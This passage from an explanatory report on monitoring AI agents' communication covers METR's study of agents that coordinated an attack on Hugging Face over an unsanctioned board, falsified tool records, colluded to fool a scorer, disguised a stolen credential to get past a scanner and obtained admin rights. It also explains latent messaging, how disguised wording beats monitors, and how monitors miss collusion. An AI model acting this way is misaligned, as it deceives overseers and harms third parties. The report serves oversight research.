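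An earlier round shows why the check is worth doing. OpenAI had first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack, METR could identify which agents wrote three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the true share was roughly 30%. The investigators had seen less than a third of the activity, and that part was selected for signs OpenAI already knew to look for. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for the board's location.

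The jump from three to six also shows that the tracing has errors. Missed matches make a record look less complete than it is, and false matches make it look more complete, so people should check a few of each by hand.

A bigger limitation is that METR's sample came from the main board, so it couldn't reveal messages sent anywhere else. For those, METR relied on its scans of the transcripts and on OpenAI's estimate that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication in the package store. METR found this estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully. A developer can fill some of this gap by sampling actions at random from the transcripts, picking out those that sent or left something for another agent, and looking for each one in the message log. It's even easier to send a test message through every listed channel and check that it appears in the log. None of these checks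 would find an agent with no transcript that used an unlogged channel.

### Keeping the records out of the agents' reach

Tracing works only if the records are accurate. At least 96 of METR's transcripts, just over 7%, contained falsified tool records, in which the agent appeared to run one command while its machine ran another. One agent apparently ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". Every case METR found was a small, obvious test like this one. METR's search also missed some cases, including one by the founder of the board, and a more careful falsification would be designed to be harder to spot.

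This was possible because part of the system that produced the records ran where agents could tamper with it. Some agents also found activity logs on their own machines that they could edit, and correctly concluded that these weren't the copy that mattered. That copy should be on a separate machine that agents can't log in to, and they should have no permission to change or delete anything there. The software that carries a message should write the log entry without the sender's involvement.

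Developers can make later changes detectable by chaining the entries together. Each entry gets a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents and from the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it, so anyone who has kept a recent fingerprint elsewhere can detect the change. The chain can't expose an entry that was false from the start, as the spoofed tool records were. Catching false entries requires a second record from a different machine, such as a log kept by the server the command was supposed to act on.

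The July board had no such protection. By 19 July, before OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, agents had obtained administrator permissions on the cluster of machines that ran the store. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed. It thinks they are unlikely to have altered the record much, but can't rule it out. People can also destroy evidence, as OpenAI did when its clean-up of 6 July erased the earlier board. Responders should copy a channel before they clean it up.

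### When the developer can't read the log

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, logs the messages, but in a form that developers can't read. The command-line version runs on a developer's computer, while the models run on OpenAI's servers. Until June 2026, Codex saved a parent agent's instructions to a subagent in plain text on the developer's computer. On 5 June OpenAI merged pull request 26210, a source code change titled "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads", and released it three days later.

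In *The Encrypted Delegation Problem*, a post of 24 July 2026 on a blog about Codex, Vaughan explains that the parent's instructions, later messages and follow-up tasks now reach the developer's computer already encrypted. Codex saves the encrypted text, leaves the readable field empty and sends the encrypted text to OpenAI's servers, which decrypt it for the subagent. OpenAI can therefore read these messages, but the developer can't. Developers can still see the commands a subagent ran and the files it changed. On 14 July, OpenAI also removed the task text from Codex's list of agents, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Encrypted Subagent Delegation*.

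*OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, an article in The Decoder, reports that developers using GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the larger models in that family, couldn't opt out of having these instructions encrypted, while the smallest model, Luna, still used readable messages. Some developers also found that tasks failed because the system couldn't decrypt the instructions.

Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer at the payment service Zolvat, filed issue 28058 on 13 June. Writing as ignatremizov in *Regression*, he objected that the change removed the readable audit trail of tasks. The practical complaint was that when a subagent does something odd, the developer can't tell whether the parent gave it a bad instruction or the subagent mishandled a good one. In the invoice system, the price subagent left out the small discrepancy on invoice 23 after the orchestrator had told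 it to "report exceptions briefly". If the firm saw only the reply, it might blame the subagent and never fix the instruction.

Others objected on principle, including a user quoted in the French trade report *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions*, who argued that if only the vendors can audit AI agents, only companies will end up with access to these tools. Vaughan also warned that companies might violate the EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems, which were then due to apply from 2 August. The EU has since postponed those rules until at least December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

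Remizov proposed a compromise. OpenAI would keep delivering encrypted instructions, but each would come with a plain-text copy for the developer's records, and Codex would reject any instruction whose copy was empty. He wrote a working version that let developers choose between encryption alone, encryption with an audit copy, and plain text.

As Vaughan describes the proposal, the parent model supplies both the encrypted instruction and the readable copy, and the developer can't compare them. The copy could therefore be vague or deliberately false. OpenAI's servers handle the instruction before encrypting it, so it would be safer for them to make the copy from that text.

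Whether OpenAI could accept even that depends on why it encrypts the messages, which it hasn't explained. The Decoder offers two possible reasons. If OpenAI wants to stop competitors from training their models on its agents' instructions, a readable copy on every developer's computer would defeat the purpose. If it wants to avoid storing customers' text on its own servers, a local copy wouldn't conflict with that.

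*The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI contributor said the protocol "remains under development" and declined the changes. On 27 July, Vaughan still described the issue as open, with no official response.

OpenAI has kept the approach in at least one related product. The multi-agent mode of the Responses API, a beta that now covers GPT-6.2 models, uses the same three operations as Codex to give agents tasks and messages. OpenAI's documentation shows encrypted messages from parent to subagent and back. A developer can see who wrote to whom and what each subagent is called, but not what the messages contain. Summaries of the models' reasoning aren't available in this mode either. Yet in describing how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI says that security teams need records that explain what agents do.

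For now, a developer who needs a complete record should use a system in which their own software carries the messages in plain text. Vaughan suggests telling the parent agent to write a summary of each task to a file before delegating it, but says the model may not always comply. Even when it does, the file contains only the parent's account of what it asked.

### Would an official board help?

The DeepMind researchers whose agents cheated at mathematics recommended giving agents attractive, monitored channels so that they have less reason to build their own. The July incident offers some support for this. Agents had more than one board, but most of their messages went to one of them, presumably because the other agents were there. An official board that was easy to find and already busy might draw agents in the same way. It would also make messages anywhere else more suspicious.

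Some of the things the agents needed were innocent at first, such as a missing file or help with a task that seemed impossible. Someone at OpenAI could have supplied the file or looked into the task.

But much of what agents discussed in July was how to fool the scorer, and no official board could allow that. They worked hard at falsifying transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them, so they would also have had reason to avoid a board that the scorer could read. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying their transcripts were always thinking of the automated scorer, not of people. Agents might therefore write freely on a board that only safety staff read and avoid one that could affect their scores, though nobody has tested this.

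A board also makes a group of agents more capable. METR thinks even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of the July group's milestones alone. Official channels didn't stop the cheating method from spreading among DeepMind's agents.

An official board is probably worth having where agents are meant to cooperate, as long as someone reads it and the developer still closes or logs the other routes. It makes no sense in a test like ExploitGym, which depends on agents working separately. A one-way channel to the staff would be better there. Agents could use it to report a broken task or ask for a file, but not to communicate with each other, because no agent could read another's messages.

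Developers could test either idea by giving similar groups of agents the same impossible tasks, with and without the official channel, and counting the messages that appear where none should be.

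## Keeping the messages in language people can read

A complete log is of little use if nobody can understand it. Codex's encrypted instructions are an extreme case, but a log can also be unreadable because the agents never used words, or used them in ways that only they understood. Requiring agents to write to one another in natural language works fairly well against wordless communication but does much less to prevent private meanings.

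### What the rule forbids

A developer enforces the rule by allowing agents to send each other only text. This prevents every kind of latent communication, but it doesn't prevent text that no person can read, such as the encoded files that took up most of the message entries on the July board. So the rule must also either ban encoded content or require agents to attach files that people can open from the log.

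The rule mostly constrains companies that run the models themselves. A developer who uses a model through another company's service normally sends and receives only text, so they cannot pass one model's internal state to another.

### How one model passes its internal state to another

A language model works in numbers and converts them into words only at the end. As the model reads, each of its layers calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and takes information from their values. The model stores both in a "KV cache" so that it doesn't have to calculate them again.

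When one agent sends text to another, the recipient reads the words and builds its own cache from scratch. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called LatentMAS that hands over the cache instead. It works as follows:

1. The first agent reads the question and its instructions. Its last layer produces a hidden state h, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in the smallest Qwen3 model).
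2. An ordinary model would use h to choose the next token and then feed that token back in. LatentMAS skips the choice and feeds h itself back in. The first layer isn't used to inputs of this kind, so the system first converts h with a matrix: e = hWₐ, where Wₐ ≈ W_out†W_in. Here W_in is the table that turns tokens into numbers, W_out turns hidden states into scores for each possible token, and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which comes as close as possible to undoing W_out.
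3. The agent repeats this for a set number of steps. With the largest model, accuracy peaked at around 40 to 80 steps and then levelled off or fell.
4. The system copies the cache from every layer of the first agent and puts it in front of the second agent's own cache. The second agent carries on as if it had done the first agent's reading and thinking itself.
5. Each agent passes its cache to the next, and only the last one writes an answer in words.

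Passing internal states between agents instead of text saves the time one agent would spend writing its reasoning token by token and the next would spend reading it. It also keeps detail that would be lost in words. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) calls text "a lossy compression of each agent's internal state".

*KVMARK* (2026) points out that agents can pass caches directly like this because they share one architecture, which makes their caches compatible. An orchestrator and subagents that all run on the same model meet this condition. For different models, *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) adds a small trained network, called a fuser, that blends the sender's cache into the recipient's. Other designs pass less. *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes one called Interlat, which sends only the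 last layer's hidden states.

### What it costs to use words

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks in maths, science, common sense and coding. They used open models from the Qwen3 family (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and the Llama 3 family (3 and 8 billion). They compared it with one model working alone and with groups of agents that pass text. In one arrangement a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn. In the other, specialists in code, maths and science answer separately and another agent combines their answers. Two results from the first arrangement show the pattern:

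| Test and model | Measure | One model | Agents passing text | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths), Qwen3-14B | Accuracy | 83.7% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| | Output tokens | 1,118 | 3,324 | 644 |
| | Seconds per run | 536 | 3,729 | 1,952 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths), Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| | Output tokens | 12,891 | 38,596 | 8,953 |
| | Seconds per run | 421 | 2,808 | 688 |

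The paper's headline accuracy gain of 14.6% is relative to a single model. Compared with agents that pass text, the average gain was only 2.8% in the first arrangement and 4.6% in the second. On some tests, including GSM8K with the 4-billion-parameter model, the agents that passed text did slightly better. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the advantage in the table amounts to one more problem solved.

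The savings in computation are much larger. LatentMAS used 70.8% fewer output tokens than agents that communicated in text in the first arrangement and 83.7% fewer in the second, and it ran about four times as fast in both.

These figures overstate the savings that developers would lose under a rule about messages, because the agents that wrote in text passed on their whole chains of thought. The price subagent in the invoice example sent the orchestrator 18 words, and replacing them with a cache would save almost nothing. Most of the savings come from reasoning without words, which a rule about messages doesn't forbid. A developer could follow the rule with subagents that think entirely in numbers and then write each other short notes in English.

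*Cache-to-Cache* also reports better accuracy and efficiency than text across a range of tasks and model pairs. But *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists the amount of data transferred as a drawback of both systems, and the need to train a fuser as another drawback of Cache-to-Cache. For example, a model with 36 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token would need 36 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 147 kilobytes, of cache per token. A 1,000-token message would take up about 147 megabytes, while the same message as text would take up about five kilobytes. To reduce the size, *KVMARK* describes a compression method that keeps only 10% to 20% of the positions in a cache.

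As far as is publicly known, no deployed product uses latent communication, but research on it continues. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), only the last of the four agents, the solver, writes text. If savings of this size hold up in large commercial models, companies that run many subagents will have a strong reason to switch.

### Could a monitor read the numbers instead?

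Zou and colleagues gave LatentMAS a "debug mode" that converts an agent's latent thoughts into readable text. This is useful for finding mistakes, but their theory suggests that a short translation could leave a lot out. They calculate that, under certain assumptions, one latent step in the 14-billion-parameter model can carry up to about 471 tokens of text, so writing out 40 steps in full could take nearly 19,000 tokens. The steps probably contain much less than that, but someone who read only the translation couldn't tell what was missing.

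Another approach is to look for suspicious exchanges without translating them. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, tried this in a simulated auction. Some of the bidders belonged to a cartel that wanted to keep prices low, and one cartel member could pass another a hidden state that didn't appear in the public record. The monitor learned only from harmless exchanges and checked each new one in three stages:

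1. How far do the numbers differ from those in harmless exchanges?
2. Did the hidden message push the recipient towards a lower bid?
3. Does the exchange contain internal features that are rare or absent in harmless exchanges?

An exchange has to pass the threshold at one stage before the next stage can raise its score further. The second stage compares the recipient's bids with those it makes in the same situation when the message is blocked or replaced by a harmless one:

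S₂ = max(0, average bid without the message − average bid with it) + 5 × D_KL

If a message lowers the average bid from 40 credits to 28, the first term is 12. If it raises the average bid, the first term is zero. D_KL measures how much the message changed the probabilities of the different bids, so the monitor can detect an influence that doesn't change the average.

The monitor scored an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.993 when both bidders ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. AUROC is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen collusive exchange a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The monitor therefore ranked about 7 pairs in 1,000 the wrong way round when the bidders shared a model and about 146 in 1,000 when they didn't. AUROC doesn't depend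 on how rare collusion is, so a developer can't use it alone to work out how many alarms will be false.

Both figures are averages over small models, with between 0.6 and 7 billion parameters. They also pool collusion through hidden states with collusion in which the cartel's intent was in public text, so they don't measure how well the monitor detects hidden messages alone. A separate test with the smallest model counted only hidden collusion. The AUROC was at least 0.917 in markets of 25 to 100 bidders, though the lowest figure is based on only eight recorded decisions. The second stage alone scored 1.000 in every market, while the first alone scored between 0.5 and 0.667, so the comparison with a blocked or harmless message seems to account for nearly all of the monitor's accuracy.

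That comparison is hard to get outside an experiment because it requires rerunning the recipient's decision without the message. The auction was also easier to monitor than real work would be. The hidden message was a single fixed code designed to produce low bids, and the researchers told the recipient to expect a private message and work out its strategic intent. LatentMAS, by contrast, passes far more than one hidden state. It is also clear in an auction which direction of influence is harmful. In the invoice example, the message about the new bank account was supposed to change the payment subagent's decision, so influence alone is no reason for suspicion.

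The experiment does show that a monitor can detect some hidden coordination without having seen examples of it. This is useful for a company that has already decided to use latent communication. But a reviewer would learn from an alarm only that an unusual message had changed a decision, not what the message meant.

Latent messages also need protection that may interfere with monitoring. *KVMARK* describes marking caches so that a recipient can detect tampering, which nobody could spot by eye. It also describes LCGuard, which alters caches before an agent sends them to make it harder for others to reconstruct sensitive information. That protects customers' data, but it might also hide evidence from a monitor.

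### A message from the July board

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July wrote more or less in English, but METR still found many of their messages hard to interpret without a lot of context. In one message, an agent asked a hesitant peer to "honor commit". METR pieced that message together from two fragments and isn't certain it did so correctly. Some of the interpretations below are also guesses.

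| Part of the message | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| "zZR" | A reply. Agents began messages with "zz" because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so these came first. |
| "ARVO36861", "KAM1196" | Shortened names of the sender and the recipient. |
| "OS0942" | The time, 09:42. A message that METR dates to 21:13 contains "OS2113". |
| "PLEASE_GO" | Go ahead. Agents used "GO", "HOLD" and "VETO" to approve, delay or block each other's plans. |
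| "TRUE_FINAL" | Submit a real final answer, which normally ends the run. |
| "DUMMY_WRONG_NOT_HMAC" | Use a deliberately wrong answer, not the flag that agents had worked out. "HMAC" is the type of code that generated the flags. |
| "firstflagPOISONED" | Your transcript shows that you saw the flag before you could have earned it, so the scorer will fail you anyway. |
| "oracle saves hundreds" | What we learn from your experiment will help hundreds of agents. |
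| "please honor commit" | Keep your promise. |

In ordinary English, the message is roughly: "Please submit a wrong answer, as you promised. You can't pass any more, and what we learn could save hundreds of others."

A glossary would be of limited help, because the same word could mean different things on the same board. Elsewhere, "commit" meant a particular version of some source code. In another message, "PREPARE_POISON" was a request for a team to load altered programs into a shared store, which has nothing to do with having seen a flag. METR had the transcripts of nearly all the agents involved but still couldn't work out what one agent meant by binding "the forge".

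Other agents had much less trouble. The main board's first message, the request for ideas, described the problem only as "no consumer", meaning that no other part of the program used the bug's output. METR often saw agents immediately understand messages like this, which seemed to contain too little information. METR suggests that the agents may have already shared the context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. If so, the subagents that understand one another best may also write the messages that are hardest for outsiders to read.

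The board's character limit on folder names explains some of the shorthand, and agents sometimes failed to post because they had exceeded it. But the limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some agents also left out words in their private reasoning, where it didn't apply. One agent whose partner had gone quiet wrote "No B. This is concerning" and then "We need set decision threshold."

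### How training can change the wording

Training is a plausible further cause. Suppose a developer rewards a team of agents for finishing a task and subtracts a little for each token they write:

reward = success − c × number of tokens

If a 24-token message and a 5-token message lead to the same result, the shorter one's reward is 19c higher. Training therefore makes the shorter one more likely, and the recipient gets better at understanding it. The formula doesn't reward the agents for being clear to anyone else. Some developers do train for brevity. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* describes Optima, a system that trains agents to shorten their messages and cut redundant exchanges.

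Researchers noticed this kind of drift in 2017, when a team at Facebook trained chatbots to negotiate over how to divide a set of objects. When both bots learned from the results, their messages diverged from human language, so the team instead trained one bot against a fixed partner that had learned to imitate people. Those models were tiny and started with little English, so the result is a poor guide to how quickly a modern model would drift. More recently, Reid and colleagues listed communication that drifts "beyond human legibility" among the safety concerns for multi-agent systems.

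The July board doesn't show whether training caused the shorthand, because neither METR nor OpenAI compared its agents with a model trained without the collaboration tool.

Training agents against a monitor creates a different problem. Imagine that a developer gives an agent one point for passing a task and takes one away whenever the monitor flags its messages. The numbers here are invented:

| What the agent does | Chance of passing | Chance of a flag | Average reward |
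|---|---|---|---|
| Does the check properly | 60% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Skips the check and says so | 90% | 80% | 0.10 |
| Skips the check and words the message innocently | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |

The penalty works against agents that openly admit to skipping the check, but agents now score best by skipping it and hiding that they did. The developer could raise the penalty. If the monitor flags disguised messages with probability f and never flags honest work, the penalty must be larger than 0.3/f for honest work to have the highest expected score, which means more than 3 points when f is 10% and more than 30 when f is 1%. If the monitor flags disguised messages no more often than honest ones, no penalty is large enough.

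This argument about incentives doesn't show how often real agents would learn to do it. A model might instead respond to the penalty by doing the check. But agents can change their wording to get past an automated scanner. When a scanner rejected a file for containing a stolen credential, one of the July agents decided to disguise the credential and keep it in the file. Developers have a similar worry about chains of thought, and METR says OpenAI tries to avoid training on them.

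It therefore seems wise to keep the monitor's findings out of the reward. People can still use them to stop a run, fix a broken task or investigate. However, the developer gives up an easy way to discourage bad behaviour. The protection is also only partial, because a developer who keeps changing the training until the alarms stop is still selecting for models that don't set them off.

### Ways of keeping messages readable

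A developer could make subagents fill in a fixed form instead of writing freely. For invoices, the form might have fields for the invoice number, the check performed, the result, the evidence and any remaining doubts. Forms are easy to search and compare, and they leave less room for private shorthand. A form with six fields and four permitted answers per field allows only 4⁶ = 4,096 possible messages, well below the 10⁸ that Christiano guessed would probably be safe.

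But a form can carry only what its designer expected. It might not have had a field for the payment subagent's question about whether the price of invoice 42 was normal. Adding a free-text box solves that, but agents can write anything in it. Forms suit routine work, where the developer knows in advance what agents need to tell one another.

Limiting the length of messages gives reviewers less to read, but it also rewards abbreviation, and agents that share a lot of context can abbreviate heavily. Limiting the number of points in a message and requiring full sentences would probably keep messages more readable than limiting the number of characters.

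Another model can restate each message in plain words before it arrives. If the recipient gets only the restatement, a private code that depends on exact wording should stop working. But if the recipient still gets the original and only the monitor gets the restatement, the two may differ in ways the monitor can't see. Developers can also use restatement as a test. If the team does much worse with restated messages, the originals may have contained something that the plain versions didn't, though it could simply be a file name that the rewriter got wrong.

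Every restatement requires an extra run of a model and adds some delay, and the rewriter may be unreliable. METR used instances of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July transcripts and found that the instances often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One wrote a readable but misleading account of a change to Hugging Face's code, which did not make clear that the change was malicious or deceptive. A rewriter that runs on the same model as the subagents may also leave their shorthand unexplained because it can interpret it without help. A developer could restate only the messages that lead to important actions, and use a different model from the subagents' to do it.

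**Testing an outside reader.** The most direct test of whether a message is readable is whether someone outside the system can use it to predict what the recipient will do next. A developer could draw a random sample of messages and ask for predictions from three readers: one that sees the task but not the message, an outsider that sees both, and a fresh copy of the recipient that also sees both. The outsider could be a person or an unrelated model. Suppose they are right 40%, 55% and 85% of the time. Then

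readability = (55 − 40) / (85 − 40) ≈ 33%.

The outsider benefited only a third as much from the message as the copy did. A developer who repeats the test during training could notice drift before the messages look strange.

The test needs a record of what recipients did, and it works only for messages that affect what they do. METR has shown one way to find such messages, which is to have a model rate messages from 1 to 5 by how much they changed the behavior of the agents that read them. Sampling mainly from the higher ratings would avoid wasting effort on messages that no agent acted on.

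A good score shows that an outsider can understand what the message tells the recipient to do or believe, but the message may still be false or incomplete. The delivery subagent's report on the receipts, for example, would pass easily because anyone could have predicted that the orchestrator would raise no objection, yet the report omits the faint scans.

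## Choosing what a monitor reads and what it does with a suspicious message

Once the messages are readable, a developer has four main choices to make: how much of the traffic the monitor considers at once, how it recognises problems, when it reads the messages, and what happens to a suspicious one. These choices depend on one another. For example, busy agents can't wait for a monitor that needs ten seconds per message, and a monitor that often raises false alarms shouldn't have the power to shut agents down.

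### One message, a conversation or the whole network

Reading each message on its own is quick, and it is enough for messages that would be dangerous in any setting, such as the one on the July board that contained other people's Hugging Face credentials. But the meaning of many messages depends on what came before. Suppose the invoice firm starts a new subagent on 3 April to clear up the two invoices on hold, and the subagent writes to the orchestrator: "The supplier confirms the new account on invoice 42. OK to pay." This is a routine message for an accounts department. It is suspicious only to a reader who remembers that the payment subagent said to hold the invoice until someone phoned the supplier, and who can't find any record of a call.

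A monitor's earlier refusals are also useful context. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents' tool calls rather than their messages. The paper points out that after a monitor blocks a dangerous action, the agent can try again with different wording, through another tool, or in several small steps. A filter that judges each attempt separately may miss that the agent is still pursuing the same goal. ClawSentry therefore records the effect and target of each action it blocks, and compares new actions with that record.

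A monitor that reads whole conversations can catch contradictions, repeated probing and requests that gradually become more serious. It takes longer because it has more text to read, and most of the messages have usually arrived by the time a pattern is clear. It also misses anything that agents spread across several conversations.

The broadest option is to monitor the whole network. *SentinelAgent* (2025) represents a run as a graph in which agents and tools are points, and messages and tool calls are arrows between them. A monitor can use the graph to check whether an agent is acting outside its role or has changed another agent's task without authority. The graph can't show whether a message is true, and it is complete only when the run is over.

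Small changes in individual agents can add up. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, ran six agents on a task with and without an attack on one of them. They described each agent's state as a list of numbers, s, and measured how far the attack moved it:

deviation = ‖s_attacked − s_normal‖ / ‖s_normal‖

No agent's state moved by more than 3%, but the combined state of the system moved by 52%. The size of this gap depends on how the researchers combined the states. If they had put the six lists end to end, the combined deviation couldn't have exceeded 3%. So the experiment is a reason to look at the system as a whole, but the 52% figure doesn't measure how much damage the attack did.

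Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents that are each safe alone may not be safe together. Giving a monitor a longer memory may not solve this. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared a monitor that judged each action alone with a "guardian" that also kept a history. When one coding agent was secretly working against the others, each monitor cut its success rate from 72% to 12%. When two agents colluded, they succeeded 30% of the time with no monitor, 30% with the memoryless one and 34% with the guardian. The margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest benefit. Still, both monitors judged one action at a time, and each colluding agent's actions could look harmless on their own. To catch the pair, a monitor would probably have to judge their actions together.

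### Rules, statistics and model judges

Fixed rules search for patterns, such as the word "ignore" followed by "instructions". They run almost instantly and are easy to understand, but they miss any attack that uses other words, and they flag harmless messages that contain the pattern.

Behavioural statistics include how often an agent writes, how long its messages are and how often it repeats a question. They are fast and can reveal patterns that no single message contains. But they ignore meaning, and the choice of statistics matters. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker can take over an agent completely while the usual measures of system health stay normal.

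A language model used as a judge can detect a threat in unfamiliar wording, but it is far slower and can be wrong in ways that are hard to predict.

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested all three methods. In their design, "Sentinels" read the traffic and report to a Coordinator, which sets the security policy and decides how to respond to each alert. A Sentinel can sit beside one agent, act as a gateway that every message must pass through, or listen to a copy of all the traffic. The prototype was a listener in a travel-planning system, where one agent planned the trip, another looked up routes and prices, and a third proposed bookings.

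For the test, Gosmar and Dahl had the language model Grok 4.7 write 500 attack messages and 500 harmless ones. The attacks included 200 attempts to slip instructions to an agent, 100 attempts to extract data and 100 cases of false, unsupported or invented content. The other 100 were misuse of tools and impersonation. Many of the harmless messages, such as authorised data exports and quotations of attacks, were deliberately easy to mistake for attacks.

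The rules were four text patterns. The statistics covered bursts of more than eight messages in ten seconds, repeated probing and unusual length. The judge was either Gemma 4 12B or Qwen3 8B, both fairly small models running on a laptop. It scored each message's risk from 0 to 1 in each of the five attack categories. The Sentinel flagged a message if its score for slipped-in instructions reached 0.70 or any other score reached 0.50.

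| Monitor | Attacks flagged (of 500) | Harmless messages flagged (of 500) | F1 | Average or typical time per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 130 | 50 | 0.38 | Under 0.1 milliseconds |
| Statistics | 28 | 0 | 0.11 | Under 0.1 milliseconds |
| Gemma 4 | 419 | 57 | 0.86 | 9.5 seconds |
| Gemma 4, rules or statistics | 419 | 84 | 0.84 | 9.5 seconds |
| Qwen3 | 217 | 11 | 0.60 | 5.6 seconds |
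| Qwen3, rules or statistics | 276 | 58 | 0.66 | 5.6 seconds |

F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect monitor and low if either precision or recall is low. Gemma 4 had a precision of 88.0% (419 of 476 flagged messages were attacks) and a recall of 83.8%, which gives an F1 of 0.86. Its false-positive rate was 57 in 500, or about 11%. F1 can mislead, because a monitor that flagged all 1,000 messages would be useless but would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67, higher than both the rules and Qwen3. F1 also depends on the share of messages that are attacks, which was half in this test and would be far smaller in real traffic.

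Adding rules to Gemma 4 made it slightly worse, because the rules caught no attacks that the model had missed and flagged 27 more harmless messages. Qwen3 had missed many more attacks, so the same rules caught 59 of them but also caused 47 false alarms. A cascade is a better way to combine the methods. Gosmar and Dahl let only the two most precise rules flag messages on their own and left every other decision to Gemma 4. The results matched those of Gemma 4 alone, and the model had 89 fewer messages to check.

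Much of Qwen3's poor performance came from its thresholds. Gosmar and Dahl split the messages in two, used one half to choose better thresholds for Qwen3, and tested them on the other half. They multiplied every threshold by 0.6, which lowered it to 0.42 for slipped-in instructions and 0.30 for anything else. On the test half, Qwen3's F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.80 and its recall from 40% to 69%, while its false-positive rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%. The same procedure barely changed Gemma 4's F1, which went from 0.88 to 0.89. Qwen3 had scored many attacks higher than harmless messages, but too low to reach the original thresholds. A developer who swaps one judge for another without resetting the thresholds could therefore lose much of the monitor's recall without noticing.

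The statistics had little data in this test because nearly every conversation was a single message. On a separate set of 100 longer conversations, half of them attacks, they flagged 40 of the 50 attacks but also 25 of the 50 harmless conversations. All 25 contained legitimate repeated questions, which the statistics couldn't distinguish from probing.

The main weakness of the evidence is that a language model wrote the messages, and another language model may find such text easier to classify than what people or working agents write. The test was also unfair to the rules, because the harder attacks mostly avoided the patterns that the rules looked for, while some harmless messages contained them on purpose. The labels are probably sound, since two people checked those of 100 messages and largely agreed with them. Almost all of the attacks were detectable from a single message, and none involved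 collusion. The 0.86 is therefore weak evidence of how well Gemma 4 would do with the delivery subagent's report on the receipts, which contained nothing false.

### Looking for departures from normal

Sentinel Agents look for kinds of trouble that someone has described in advance. LumiMAS, a system by Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LumiMAS*, instead learns what an application's runs normally look like and flags runs that differ. It works in four steps:

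1. It logs when each agent starts and stops, every call to a language model and every use of a tool.
2. It turns the log into two sets of numbers. One describes performance, such as duration and tokens used. The other represents the meaning of what the models wrote.
3. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, processes the numbers. Because it has practised only on normal runs, it rebuilds those well and unusual ones badly. LumiMAS flags a run when the difference between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones passes a threshold.
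4. For flagged runs, two agents based on language models then try to work out what kind of failure occurred and which agent started it.

The researchers simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each application and tested LumiMAS on 200 others, half of which contained a failure. They compared it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, used as a judge.

| Failure | LumiMAS: F1 | LumiMAS: false-positive rate | GPT-4o: F1 | GPT-4o: false-positive rate |
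|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 0.73 | 12% | 0.33 | 6% |
| Biased answers | 0.66 | 33% | 0.91 | 11% |
| Malicious text in the user's request | 0.80 | 24% | 0.75 | 49% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 0.94 | 6% | 0.68 | 87% |
| False data in the agents' database | 0.54 | 65% | 0.81 | 30% |

LumiMAS did best on the web page attack, which lured agents into following one link after another and so changed how long they worked and how often they used tools. When the database contained false data, LumiMAS scored below the 0.67 that a monitor would get by flagging everything, though a version that looked only at the meaning of the text scored 0.71. Bias was also hard to detect, perhaps because it came from the model's own training and was therefore present in normal runs.

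LumiMAS takes an average of 0.057 seconds to reach a decision and uses no tokens, while the fastest method that used a language model took 8.4 seconds. Training takes about five minutes on a graphics processor or just over an hour on an ordinary processor. The explanation agents add time and token use because they run on language models. They removed about 60% of the false alarms but tended to mistake deliberate attacks for hallucinations.

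The developer may also have to retrain the monitor after changing the application, such as by replacing a tool, and needs a large set of runs that are known to be normal. Solomon and colleagues used examples of failures to choose the threshold, so their method still relied partly on knowing in advance what could go wrong.

A bigger problem is that subagents' normal behaviour may already be bad. If delivery subagents have always left out faint scans, LumiMAS would learn that leaving them out is normal, and might even flag the first report that included them. A model judge with a written standard doesn't have this weakness if it can detect when something is missing. The two designs therefore complement each other, especially if a detector that needs little compute selects the runs for the judge to read.

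### Before delivery, alongside the work or afterwards

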